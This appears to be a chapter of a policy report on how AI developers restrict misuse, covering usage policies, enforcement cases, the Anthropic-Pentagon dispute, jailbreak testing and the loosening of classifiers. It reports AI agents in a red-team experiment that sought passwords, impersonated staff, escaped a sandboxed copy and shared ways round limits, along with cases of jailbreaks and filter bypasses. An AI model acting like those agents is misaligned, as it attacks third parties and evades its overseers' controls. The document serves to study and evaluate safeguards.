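A developer that cannot block a use can still forbid it in a usage policy that every account holder accepts, a contract with one customer, or the licence of a downloadable model. All of these bans rely on users keeping their promise to comply. A hospital that depends on its account has good reason to comply, while a fraudster who can quickly open another account has almost none.

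Written limits can depend on facts that a filter cannot detect. A classifier usually can't determine whether a person named in a prompt is American, or whether an officer will check a target before a weapon fires, but a contract can restrict use based on either. A developer can also set different terms for different customers. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) notes that Anthropic's policy for the US military's suppliers permitted offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence.

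An exception written into a usage policy or contract may not change how the model behaves. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners adjusted the service.

### From detection to court

Enforcement usually begins when an automated monitor flags suspicious activity and staff investigate. The developer can then warn the user, suspend the account, inform the police or sue.

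In November 2025, Anthropic published an unusually full account of enforcing its usage policy. Two months earlier, it had noticed suspicious use of its coding tool and traced it to a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had targeted about thirty organisations and broken into a few. Over ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, notified victims and worked with the authorities. The attackers had told the model they worked for a security firm and were running defensive tests. They had violated the usage policy from the start, but had already broken into some organisations before Anthropic banned them.

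Anthropic could investigate because the traffic ran through its own service. A developer sees less when another company runs the product.

| Step | Developer's own app | Another company's product, through the API | Model on the customer's own systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Prompts, answers and account history | Prompts and answers, unless the contract forbids keeping them; often not who wrote them | Only what the customer reports |
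| Warning | Goes to the user | Goes to the company, which has to find the user | Goes to the customer, which has to search its own logs |
| Suspension | Stops one account | Stops the whole product, or one user if the company supplies identifiers | May stop only future versions and support |
| Legal action | Rests on the developer's own records | Rests on a contract with the company, not with its users | Rests largely on evidence the customer holds |

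If a customer of a travel agency uses the agency's chatbot to write phishing emails, asking the agency to find the culprit is usually better than suspending its account. However, the agency then has to investigate one of its own paying customers.

Lawsuits are slower and rarer than suspensions. In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group that had used stolen customer credentials to reach OpenAI's image generator on Microsoft's cloud, bypassed its filters and resold the access. A court let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on. Two months later, the company named four alleged members, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. The group had no contract with Microsoft for the stolen accounts, so Microsoft relied on laws against computer intrusion and other wrongs. The case shows that a lawsuit can disrupt a resale business, but is rarely fast enough to stop an attack in progress.

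### How often people comply

OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had disrupted, since February 2024, more than 40 networks that broke its usage policies. Like Anthropic's count of fraudulent accounts, this figure includes only misuse that the company detected and chose to publish.

Outside researchers can estimate a violation rate more closely by testing products themselves. They have done this with custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users build and share in OpenAI's GPT Store. *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (2025) lists their parts: instructions, extra files, suggested opening questions, built-in abilities such as web search, and connections to outside services. OpenAI runs custom GPTs on its own servers, so it is better able to enforce its policy here than almost anywhere else.

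Some builders hardly hid that they were violating OpenAI's policy, which banned GPTs built for romantic companionship. *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (2024) found that a search for "girlfriend" returned several chatbots with that label.

Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues measured the problem more systematically in *Towards Safer Chatbots* (2025). They took 782 custom GPTs for romance, cybersecurity and academic work, and used a language model to write prompts that might get each one to break OpenAI's policies. Another model judged the replies and found signs of a violation in 58.7% of the GPTs. Its judgments closely matched those of human reviewers on a sample.

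That rate comes from prompts written to provoke violations, in categories where the researchers expected them, so an ordinary user asking for a recipe would see far fewer. The researchers also found that popular GPTs complied no better than obscure ones, which suggests that OpenAI was not focusing its reviews on the most-used products.

Most of the violations came from the underlying OpenAI models, not from anything the builders had added. OpenAI's policy therefore forbade builders to offer some things its own models would readily do. Changing the models or filtering their outputs might fix that, but stricter vetting of builders would not.

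### The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense

The US Department of Defense began using Anthropic's Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security customers, in March 2025. The terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human decision. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that these limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or read the department's prompts. A monitor scored each prompt for risk, but it could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores.

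In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Amodei's objections were largely about reliability. He thought Claude could not yet conduct autonomous warfare dependably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake, and that when used for surveillance, it might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. He told the department that Anthropic based the limits on its knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes" and was not trying to second-guess the department's military expertise.

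This argument is strong for weapons, because the developer knows a lot about how its model fails and nobody can reverse a strike on the wrong target. It also implies that the ban should end once the model is reliable enough. The argument is weaker for surveillance, which a more reliable model would make easier. On surveillance, Anthropic relied more on its own values and on the claim that AI allows surveillance that existing law did not anticipate.

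Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company three days to agree. He said that otherwise he would exclude it as a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits.

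Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with a six-month phase-out for some, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

The department gave its reasons in a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, an under secretary, who wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter the model during a military operation. He also cited an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about the use of Claude in one operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the court record linked this episode to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and Anthropic suggested it was a misunderstanding.

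An army has reason to worry about a supplier that might object during a crisis. But there was little evidence that Anthropic could sabotage a model already in use. The company hands over a finished model that it cannot change or shut down afterward, and the department and its cloud providers test each version before use. Government lawyers later backed away from the claim that Anthropic had hidden access and relied mainly on the government's lack of trust in the company.

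According to Anthropic's appeal brief (2026), Hegseth had excluded the company under two separate laws. The two cases have gone in opposite directions. On 27 August the California court set aside the exclusion under the older and narrower law, which concerns sabotage by an "adversary". It ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, and noted that officials had kept negotiating a contract with the company and discussing uses of Mythos.

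On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under the other law, passed in 2018. The majority held that this law covers anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. Anthropic cannot access a deployed copy, but it shapes each new version through training, and the court thought the department could not be expected to keep using an old version forever. The majority also found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on AI regulation.

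Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had aimed the law at deception, not at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes.

Anthropic had given Claude's unpredictability as a reason to keep it out of autonomous weapons. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that two of the judges at the May hearing suggested this unpredictability also justified the department's distrust, and that one of them, Neomi Rao, called the model "a fundamental black box".

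Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The company argued that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending in late November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably accept it. The exclusion under the 2018 law stands until a court rules otherwise.

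Anthropic kept its two limits but lost the Pentagon as a customer, even for uses that nobody disputed. Keeping the limits also did not determine how the military would use AI. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. That agreement reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. A developer can refuse to supply its model for uses it considers unsafe, but a customer this large can look for a supplier with looser terms.

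### European rules on an excluded use

The law can strengthen a developer's exclusion of civilian uses. The European Union's AI Act, which does not apply to purely military systems, classes uses such as ranking job applicants or scoring people for credit as "high-risk". The company responsible for a high-risk system must manage its risks, document how it works, arrange human oversight and have its compliance assessed.

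Suppose a recruitment agency ranks applicants with a general chatbot whose maker has excluded its use for hiring decisions. Under Article 25, the agency has made the system high-risk by changing its intended purpose, so the law treats the agency as the provider, and the agency takes on those duties. The chatbot's maker is no longer the provider of that system.

The original maker must still cooperate with the new provider and give it the information it needs, unless the maker has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. In that case, the agency would have to document and assess the system without the maker's help. The rule gives makers a good reason to write exclusions and customers a reason to read them, but it does not stop the agency from pasting in the applications.

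A maker can't safely rely on terms that exclude hiring if it advertises the chatbot to recruiters, because the Act defines intended purpose partly by sales material. Even if its terms exclude a use, the maker of a general-purpose model must still give companies that build the model into their own systems documentation covering its capabilities, limits and acceptable use policy. Some open-source models are exempt from this duty.

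The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as toys. On that timetable, the recruitment agency would be breaking its contract today but would not yet have the duties of a high-risk provider. Data protection and discrimination law would still apply to it.

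### Licences without a means of withdrawal

The licence of a downloadable model can contain the same bans as a usage policy. Meta's licence for Llama 2, a model it released in 2023, prohibited military use and espionage. Meta could end the licence of anyone who broke its terms, and they then had to delete the model, but Meta had no way to check whether they did.

In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had built ChatBIT, a military chatbot, on a Llama model. The six researchers came from three institutions, two of them under the Chinese army's main research academy. They had fine-tuned the model to gather and process intelligence and to help with operational decisions. Meta said that any use by the Chinese army was unauthorised and against its policy, but it could do little about a copy already on someone else's computers.

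The case is clear evidence that the ban did not prevent the use, but much weaker evidence of a military benefit. The researchers had added only about 100,000 military dialogues, a tiny amount for model training, and it was unclear whether anyone had put the chatbot into service. A few days after the report, Meta opened Llama to US defence agencies and their contractors.

Licence terms restrain companies that a court can reach. A listed company that builds a product on a model has lawyers and a reputation to protect, and its customers may ask to see the licence. The terms do much less to restrain criminals or foreign armies.

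Bans on particular uses also conflict with the usual meaning of open source. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reproduces the standard definition, which forbids licences that discriminate against groups of people or fields of work. A developer that wants to exclude weapons research, or one country's army, can publish the weights, but they won't be open source under that definition.

If usage policies and contracts fail to prevent misuse, the model may not refuse harmful requests either. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks it was given.

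### How long a capability stays scarce

Open weights also limit what a developer can achieve by restricting a closed model, which it hosts without publishing the weights. Once a downloadable model has the same dangerous skill, a criminal has little need to get past the restriction. The restriction can therefore keep the skill scarce only until roughly the time such a model becomes available.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates the delay between closed and open-weight models by finding the first publicly available closed model to match the best open-weight model's score on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

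When Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, the model was 64 days behind. The gap has grown by a day each day since, and will shrink again when a better open-weight model appears.

Other estimates use different tests. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one index, and Mozilla compares the length of the tasks that models can complete. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* give estimates for hacking, which matters more for the restrictions of 2026.

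| Estimate | Ability compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General, best open-weight model | 3 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General, best American open-weight model | 6 months |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

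AISI's estimate of how far open-weight models lag in hacking has shortened considerably from the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025. Public tests may understate the lag. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on tests whose questions anyone can see and 8 to 10 months on private ones, possibly because public questions end up in training data.

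These lags run from the day a comparable closed model became publicly available, which can be later than the start of a restriction. Suppose a developer gives a hacking model to vetted defenders in January and releases it to everyone in March, and an open-weight model matches it in July. The measured lag is four months, but the defenders had a six-month start on criminals who needed a downloadable copy. If the developer had kept the model restricted until December, the restriction would have added little protection against those criminals after July, while still keeping honest users from using the model.

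Events since April fit this pattern. On 29 October, less than seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 could also turn Firefox patches into working attacks. It succeeded on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, using security fixes that were already public but had not yet reached users. This shows that a skill Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release had become available for download, at least in part. The two models were tested differently, so the results do not show that GLM 5.3 equals Mythos Preview in general.

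*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) treats this as a reason to stop arguing about who should have access. That goes too far, because six months is still a useful head start for defenders. The Decoder reports AISI's more modest conclusion that a shorter lag leaves defenders less time to prepare.

The lag matters much less after a failed behaviour evaluation. If a developer restricts a model because it deceives users or deletes their files, the restriction still protects the people who can't use it from its faults, even if they can download an equally capable rival.

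## Testing a restriction and deciding when to loosen it

A developer that restricts a model has to show that the people it is worried about can no longer get the harmful help. Four kinds of evidence are relevant, and each has gaps.

| Evidence | Typical test | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Send plain harmful requests from every part of the barred class and count the blocks | Disguised requests, and harms that nobody put on the list |
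| Resistance | Pay experts, or run software, to get past the block | Attackers with more time or skill than the testers |
| Monitoring | Watch real traffic and accounts, and invite outside reports | Misuse that looks innocent, and customers whose records the developer doesn't keep |
| Substitution | Give the same task to other models that a blocked user could turn to | Small differences in reliability that add up over a long task |

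Testing a restriction's coverage requires a list of what it should catch. After Fable 5 returned in July 2026, Anthropic published such a list for the model's cyber classifiers. They should block everything in a prohibited group, such as ransomware and sabotage of water systems, as well as high-risk work that security professionals also do, such as writing exploits. They should allow debugging and log analysis. Scams that involve no malware are outside the classifiers' scope, so the classifiers could pass a coverage test even if a tester got Fable 5 to write a fraudulent email.

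Part of Anthropic's list also changes over time. The company wants to block Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find, and to allow it to find the rest. As those models improve, some requests that were once blocked should be allowed, so an old set of test questions gradually stops measuring whether Fable 5 blocks the right requests.

Testers also need to check each layer of protection separately. In October 2026, OpenAI gave the biosecurity evaluator SecureBio several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra, including one with the biology classifiers turned off. In one test, SecureBio asked an agent to help evade the screening that DNA manufacturers apply to orders. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), versions with full safeguards refused every request. The version without classifiers refused only 2.1% of requests, although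 earlier models had refused all of them at the same stage.

A test of the finished product would have given a perfect score and would not have shown that one layer, the model's own refusals, had almost disappeared. That layer matters because an attacker may get past the classifiers, and OpenAI may turn them off for approved users. SecureBio reported the problem on 30 October. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every request even without classifiers, and released the model on 17 November.

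### How Google tested Gemini 4 Argon

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) treats coverage and resistance separately. It evaluates coverage for cybersecurity and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm. It covers resistance, which it calls "adversarial robustness", for cybersecurity and for chemical and biological harm, and considers how severe a jailbreak is as well as how robust the safeguards are. Independent testers also took part in Google's assessment of these misuse risks.

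Running the two tests separately is useful because a filter can pass one and fail the other. It might recognise every plain request for a nerve agent but miss the same request spread over twenty messages. Another filter might resist every attempt to evade it on the ten subjects its makers thought of, but offer no protection on an eleventh.

Trajectory Labs, an AI safety research company, tested what Argon would do when its user had asked for nothing obviously dangerous. In November, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported the experiment in *谷歌Gemini 4 Argon安全测试失控* (2026). The researchers left the API's safeguards on and told about 40 Argon agents never to stop or give up. They asked the agents for the official answers to nonexistent problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark.

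The agents began probing Epoch AI's real website for administrators' passwords and evaluation logs. Epoch AI noticed and set up a "hotline" through which the agents could write to its staff. Over the next three hours, the agents sent 487 messages, posing in some as Epoch AI employees. They also sent 36,411 requests, more than three a second, to an interface the researchers had set up.

The next day, Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI agreed to continue on a local copy of the website. Some agents recognised the copy, looked up the address of the real site and reconnected to it. After the researchers blocked direct connections, one agent read the real site through an outside web-reading service. The agents also used a software package repository as a message board to share ways around the limits.

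The experiment is poor evidence of how often Argon misbehaves in ordinary work, since the task was impossible and the instructions forbade the agents to quit. The counts also don't show how many further attempts the safeguards stopped. But the experiment does reveal a gap in the safeguards. A filter that looks for users who want to hack something is unlikely to flag a request for the answers to maths problems. The agents themselves chose to attack, so a safeguard would have had to check their actions as well as the user's request.

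### How long safeguards withstand experts

The UK AI Security Institute measures resistance partly by how much effort its own experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference in that effort between two models released six months apart. The government's summary, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes this as a rise from minutes to several hours. Every system the institute tested was still vulnerable to some kind of bypass.

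More recent work fits the same pattern. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, May 2026) reported that the institute's team had recently needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. That is a great improvement on ten minutes, but a criminal group could easily spend a week trying.

The improvement is also uneven. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's attacks on models, explains that companies have strengthened their models against only some misuse requests. People online may therefore get a model to write something toxic soon after its release, even if it looks robust in its system card. The team took about half an hour to break some companies' latest models and about five hours to break others.

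FAR.AI, a research non-profit, puts a price on resistance instead. It broke known jailbreaks into components, wrote software to recombine them and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates what an attacker using its software would have to spend to find one:

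| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; more than $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Less than $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all subjects, $24 for hacking alone |

These prices assume a low-effort attacker. For some models, an expert who learned from each result found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. The UK institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, according to the security company Penligent's summary of OpenAI's system card. FAR.AI's software found none. OpenAI had fixed the reported attacks by the time FAR.AI tested, so the two results are compatible, but a developer that had seen only FAR.AI's would have been too confident.

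FAR.AI expects that someone refused by Fable 5 will try several other models, so Anthropic's strong safeguards protect the public less if Grok will give similar help for $24. How much less depends on whether Grok is good enough at the task. The prices measure only how hard it is to get an answer, so a developer also has to compare what the models can do once an attacker gets past their safeguards. That comparison should include open-weight models, which the AI Security Institute found to be only months behind closed ones in hacking.

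### What a clean test can prove

Suppose testers make *n* attempts to get past a restriction and all of them fail. If the attempts are independent and each has the same probability *p* of success, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large.

Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. With 300 failed attempts, the bound is about 1% per attempt. The true rate could be far lower, or zero, but the test can't establish that.

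Even if each attempt has only a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 200 independent attempts has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

| Failed attempts in the test | Upper bound per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 200 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | almost 100% |
| 300 | about 1% | 87% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | 18% |
| 30,000 | about 0.01% | 2% |

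Real attempts are not independent, most obviously because attackers learn about the filter from each block. Once they find a method that works, they can reuse it or publish it, so their success rate may be near zero for 150 attempts and near 100% afterwards. A developer can also learn from the attempts and suspend an account after its tenth suspicious request, which makes 200 attempts harder to complete than the formula implies.

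Testers' attempts also tend to resemble one another. Suppose the 300 attempts consisted of 10 techniques in 30 wordings each, and all the wordings of a technique succeed or fail together. The testers have then effectively made 10 attempts, and the upper bound is 26%, not 1%.

Attackers also differ in how often they succeed. The security company Gray Swan runs public contests in which people attack anonymous models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that in a November 2026 contest, 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages and broke a model's safeguards 157,308 times, a success rate of 2.8%. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, succeeded at all, averaging 133 breaks each. If every message had had the same 2.8% chance of success, anyone who sent 100 would have had a 94% chance of at least one break. Some who never succeeded may have given up after a few messages, but skill and reusable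 methods probably explain much of the gap. Success rates also varied by model, from 0.3% of attempts for the hardest to break to 11.4% for the easiest.

An average success rate can therefore make the risk look higher or lower than it is. Suppose one attacker in a hundred always succeeds and the other 99 never do. The average is 1%, and an attacker picked at random has a 1% chance of succeeding within 200 attempts, rather than the 87% they would have if each attempt independently had a 1% chance. The developer still has a serious problem, because the successful attacker can post the method online.

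Fable 5's private contest is an example of a clean result that did not generalise. All 2,000 submissions failed, so the rule of three would put the upper bound on the success rate at 0.15% per attempt. The UK institute nevertheless found a jailbreak for single questions within hours. Its testers were not a random sample from the same group of contestants, and the bound applies only to attempts like those in the test, not to attempts by better attackers.

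### Rating the severity of a bypass

After the dispute over Amazon's report, Anthropic began drafting a common scale that rates each bypass on four criteria. Simply counting bypasses gives one that produces a debugging tip the same weight as one that produces a working attack on a bank.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds experts up |
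| Breadth | The method works on a single vulnerability | The same method works for many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attacker needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | The method is already public |

In Anthropic's draft, the sum of the four scores determines a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the bypass gets level 0 without further scoring, however easy or well known it is. Assessors may raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it if a narrow, unreliable method had exposed a critical flaw in widely used software, or if the developer had no quick way to fix the problem.

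Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a serious flaw in common software that became public in December 2021, to show why timing matters. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw just before then would have been severe, assuming no other tool could find it. Today any scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would get level 0 even if the model gave the same answer.

This is a sensible way to measure what an attacker gains. Under it, the Amazon finding would probably have been level 0, since every model Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration. However, the rule makes one company's rating depend on how careful other companies are. If a rival releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards, a bypass of the first company's model gets a lower severity rating, even though the public is in more danger than before.

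Discoverability can also change overnight, because a method that a researcher reported in confidence goes from a low score to the top score once somebody posts it. A developer that delays a repair because the total is low is relying on the researcher to keep the method private.

The scale doesn't specify who does the scoring, and developers have an interest in low scores. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Adam Gleave and co-authors complain that AI companies listen to outside testers but dispute the severity of their findings, set their own timetables for repairs and don't guarantee that they will act. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release, so he speaks from experience but is also a party to the dispute. A shared scale would at least let a tester and a company identify which of the four scores they disagree about. Anthropic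 has promised to begin work on preliminary defences as soon as it confirms a bypass of the most severe kind, but it has set no comparable deadline for the levels below.

### Narrowing Fable 5's biology filter

Loosening a restriction raises the same questions as imposing one, but the decision is harder because the developer and its customers both want the restriction loosened. For example, Anthropic accepted a very wide safety margin in Fable 5's biology classifier at launch because building a better filter first would have delayed the whole release by weeks or months.

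On 7 August Anthropic replaced the classifier with a narrower one. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports an 85% drop in biology fallbacks. That figure comes from the company's own tests and covers all its products together, so the change in any one product may have been larger or smaller. The company expected the biggest improvement for people asking about lab results, symptoms or schoolwork, and for doctors and nurses. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research.

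Anthropic justified the change by arguing that the classifier had improved. It still thought that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant help that was unavailable elsewhere. Over several weeks, staff rewrote the rules that define what the classifier should catch, described the harmless uses in detail and consulted experts inside and outside the company. They then retrained the classifier and checked that it would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research.

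The announcement says "generally" instead of giving a miss rate, the share of harmful requests that the new classifier lets through. Readers can't calculate that rate from the drop in fallbacks. Suppose 1,000 biology requests used to fall back, five of them harmful, and only 150 do now. Those 150 might include all five harmful requests or none of them.

A developer that only narrows the safety margin of the same classifier gets fewer fallbacks but misses more harmful requests. Training a classifier to better distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones can reduce fallbacks without letting more harmful requests through. Anthropic said it had improved the training, and the weeks of work make that plausible. To confirm it, Anthropic would have to publish how the old and new classifiers performed on the same harmful requests, including disguised ones.

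The restriction also loosened less visibly, through a change in the fallback model that answers flagged requests. At launch, these requests went to Claude Opus 4.8. By August, flagged biology requests went to Opus 5, a newer and generally more capable model. A stronger fallback gives more help to honest users flagged by mistake, and possibly to dishonest users flagged correctly. A developer that upgrades the fallback should therefore test the dangerous subjects again, even if the classifier stays the same.

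Outsiders can supply some of the missing evidence. SecureBio has a set of 542 biology prompts, called BioTIER, that experts wrote and sorted by risk. One score measures how often a model refuses hazardous prompts, and another how often it answers harmless or borderline ones. Since October 2026, SecureBio has run the set regularly on many models, because a system card describes the safeguards only around the time of release. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports two recent changes that look very different:

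| Model and period | Hazardous prompts refused | Harmless or borderline prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, 29 October to 5 November | About 99% throughout | 37.3%, rising to 56.7% |
| Grok 4.7, early October to early November | 88.5%, falling to about 80% | About 97% to 99% throughout |

Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released with safeguards like Fable 5.1's, became much more useful for ordinary biology with hardly any change in its refusals of hazardous prompts. A successful loosening should have this result. Grok 4.7 already answered nearly every harmless question, so its users had little to gain, but the share of hazardous prompts it failed to refuse rose from 11.5% to about 20%.

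BioTIER is a fixed set of questions, so it mainly tests coverage. A classifier could keep scoring 99% on it while becoming easier to jailbreak. Small changes are also hard to measure. If an old filter missed 5 of 500 harmful prompts and a new one missed 8, chance could easily explain the difference, even though a true rise of that size would mean 60% more misses.

Safeguards can also tighten without notice. When SecureBio repeated its tests on Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share of hazardous prompts refused had risen from 46% to 74%. Almost all the refusals now came from a filter in the API, whereas earlier they had come from the model itself. Any single measurement of a hosted model can therefore go out of date quickly.

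### From a short list to general release

Loosening the restrictions on GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon meant giving more people access. OpenAI had blocked the specific attacks on Sol that the UK institute reported before launch, but the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

Nobody could show that no bypasses remained, and general release therefore had to rest on a judgement that the remaining ones were tolerable. OpenAI had kept its first list of users short at the government's request, and a restriction imposed for political reasons can end when the politics change, without any new result about the model. FAR.AI's test in July was encouraging, but it used a single automated method, and a lack of such tests had not been the obstacle a month earlier.

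Google moved faster and tied the wider release more clearly to a safeguard. It announced the defenders' version of Argon on 30 September. The software company Future AGI reports that the model became generally available through the Gemini API on 13 October, with real-time screening that uses the whole conversation to detect cyber and biological misuse. Google published Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) on the same day.

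So only the defenders had access to Argon for 13 days. Members of Project Glasswing had about two months between Mythos Preview and the public release of Fable 5. Thirteen days is enough time to scan important software for flaws, but often not enough to fix them and get the fixes installed. If Google wanted to give defenders a real head start, it should have based the length of the restriction on how quickly they were patching, as well as on whether the new screening was ready.

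The three cases call for different evidence. Anthropic let the same users ask Fable 5 for more, so it most needed to know how many harmful requests the new classifier missed. OpenAI and Google let unvetted people use models that only vetted people had used before, so they needed to know how well the public safeguards would withstand attackers whom the vetting had kept out. Reports from the first users are weak evidence of this, because a bank's security team, for example, has no reason to work hard at jailbreaking a model it is already allowed to use for security work.

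A developer can reduce the risk by loosening one restriction at a time and being ready to restore the old setting. If it admits new users one week and narrows a filter the next, it has a better chance of tracing a rise in misuse to its cause. The longer a developer waits to reverse a change, the harder it becomes. News of the Trajectory Labs experiment came five weeks after Argon's general release in the API. Google can still put stricter limits on agents that run unattended, but doing so would now disrupt customers who have built products on them.

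## Choosing between restricting, retraining and withholding

Large AI developers publish frameworks that set out in advance what they will do when a model fails to meet a safety threshold. Most of these frameworks forbid release while the risk is unacceptable, but let the company decide what level of risk is acceptable and whether to reach it by restricting the model, retraining it or withholding it.

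### What the frameworks require

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared the policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It found that nine of the policies set conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development. Meta's policy listed "Do not release" beside its high risk threshold, and G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, promised to restrict any model for which it could not achieve the required protections.

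The table compares four of the developers, using Google DeepMind's 2025 framework and the other companies' 2026 documents.

| Company | Rule when the risk is too high | Where restriction comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Delay a "highly capable" model, but only in two situations that depend on competitors | Trusted users can get exemptions from the classifiers |
| OpenAI | Do not deploy until further measures reduce the risk enough | Advisers can recommend different deployment conditions |
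| Google DeepMind | Do not release until an internal body accepts the safety case | The scope of the release counts towards acceptance |
| xAI | Do not proceed unless the risk is acceptable | Full functions can go to trusted parties only |

Anthropic's policy used to set out a more definite sequence of steps. Under the version METR quotes, if the company could not put a required safeguard in place immediately, it could use interim measures, such as sending requests on one subject to a weaker model. If those measures were not enough, it had to withdraw the model and replace it with one below the threshold.

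Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. The version that took effect in July separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow if other developers don't. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace of AI development.

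Anthropic's firm commitments to delay apply to models that could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost, or that come with a dramatic acceleration in AI progress. Anthropic will delay such a model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the catastrophic risk, it will delay its own model until its protections are as good. In other cases it "would strongly consider" a pause. Anthropic (2026) also clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit.

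The chief executive and a designated safety officer decide. If they rely heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose much of the risk, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the decision. Every three to six months, the company must publish a report explaining whether it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks.

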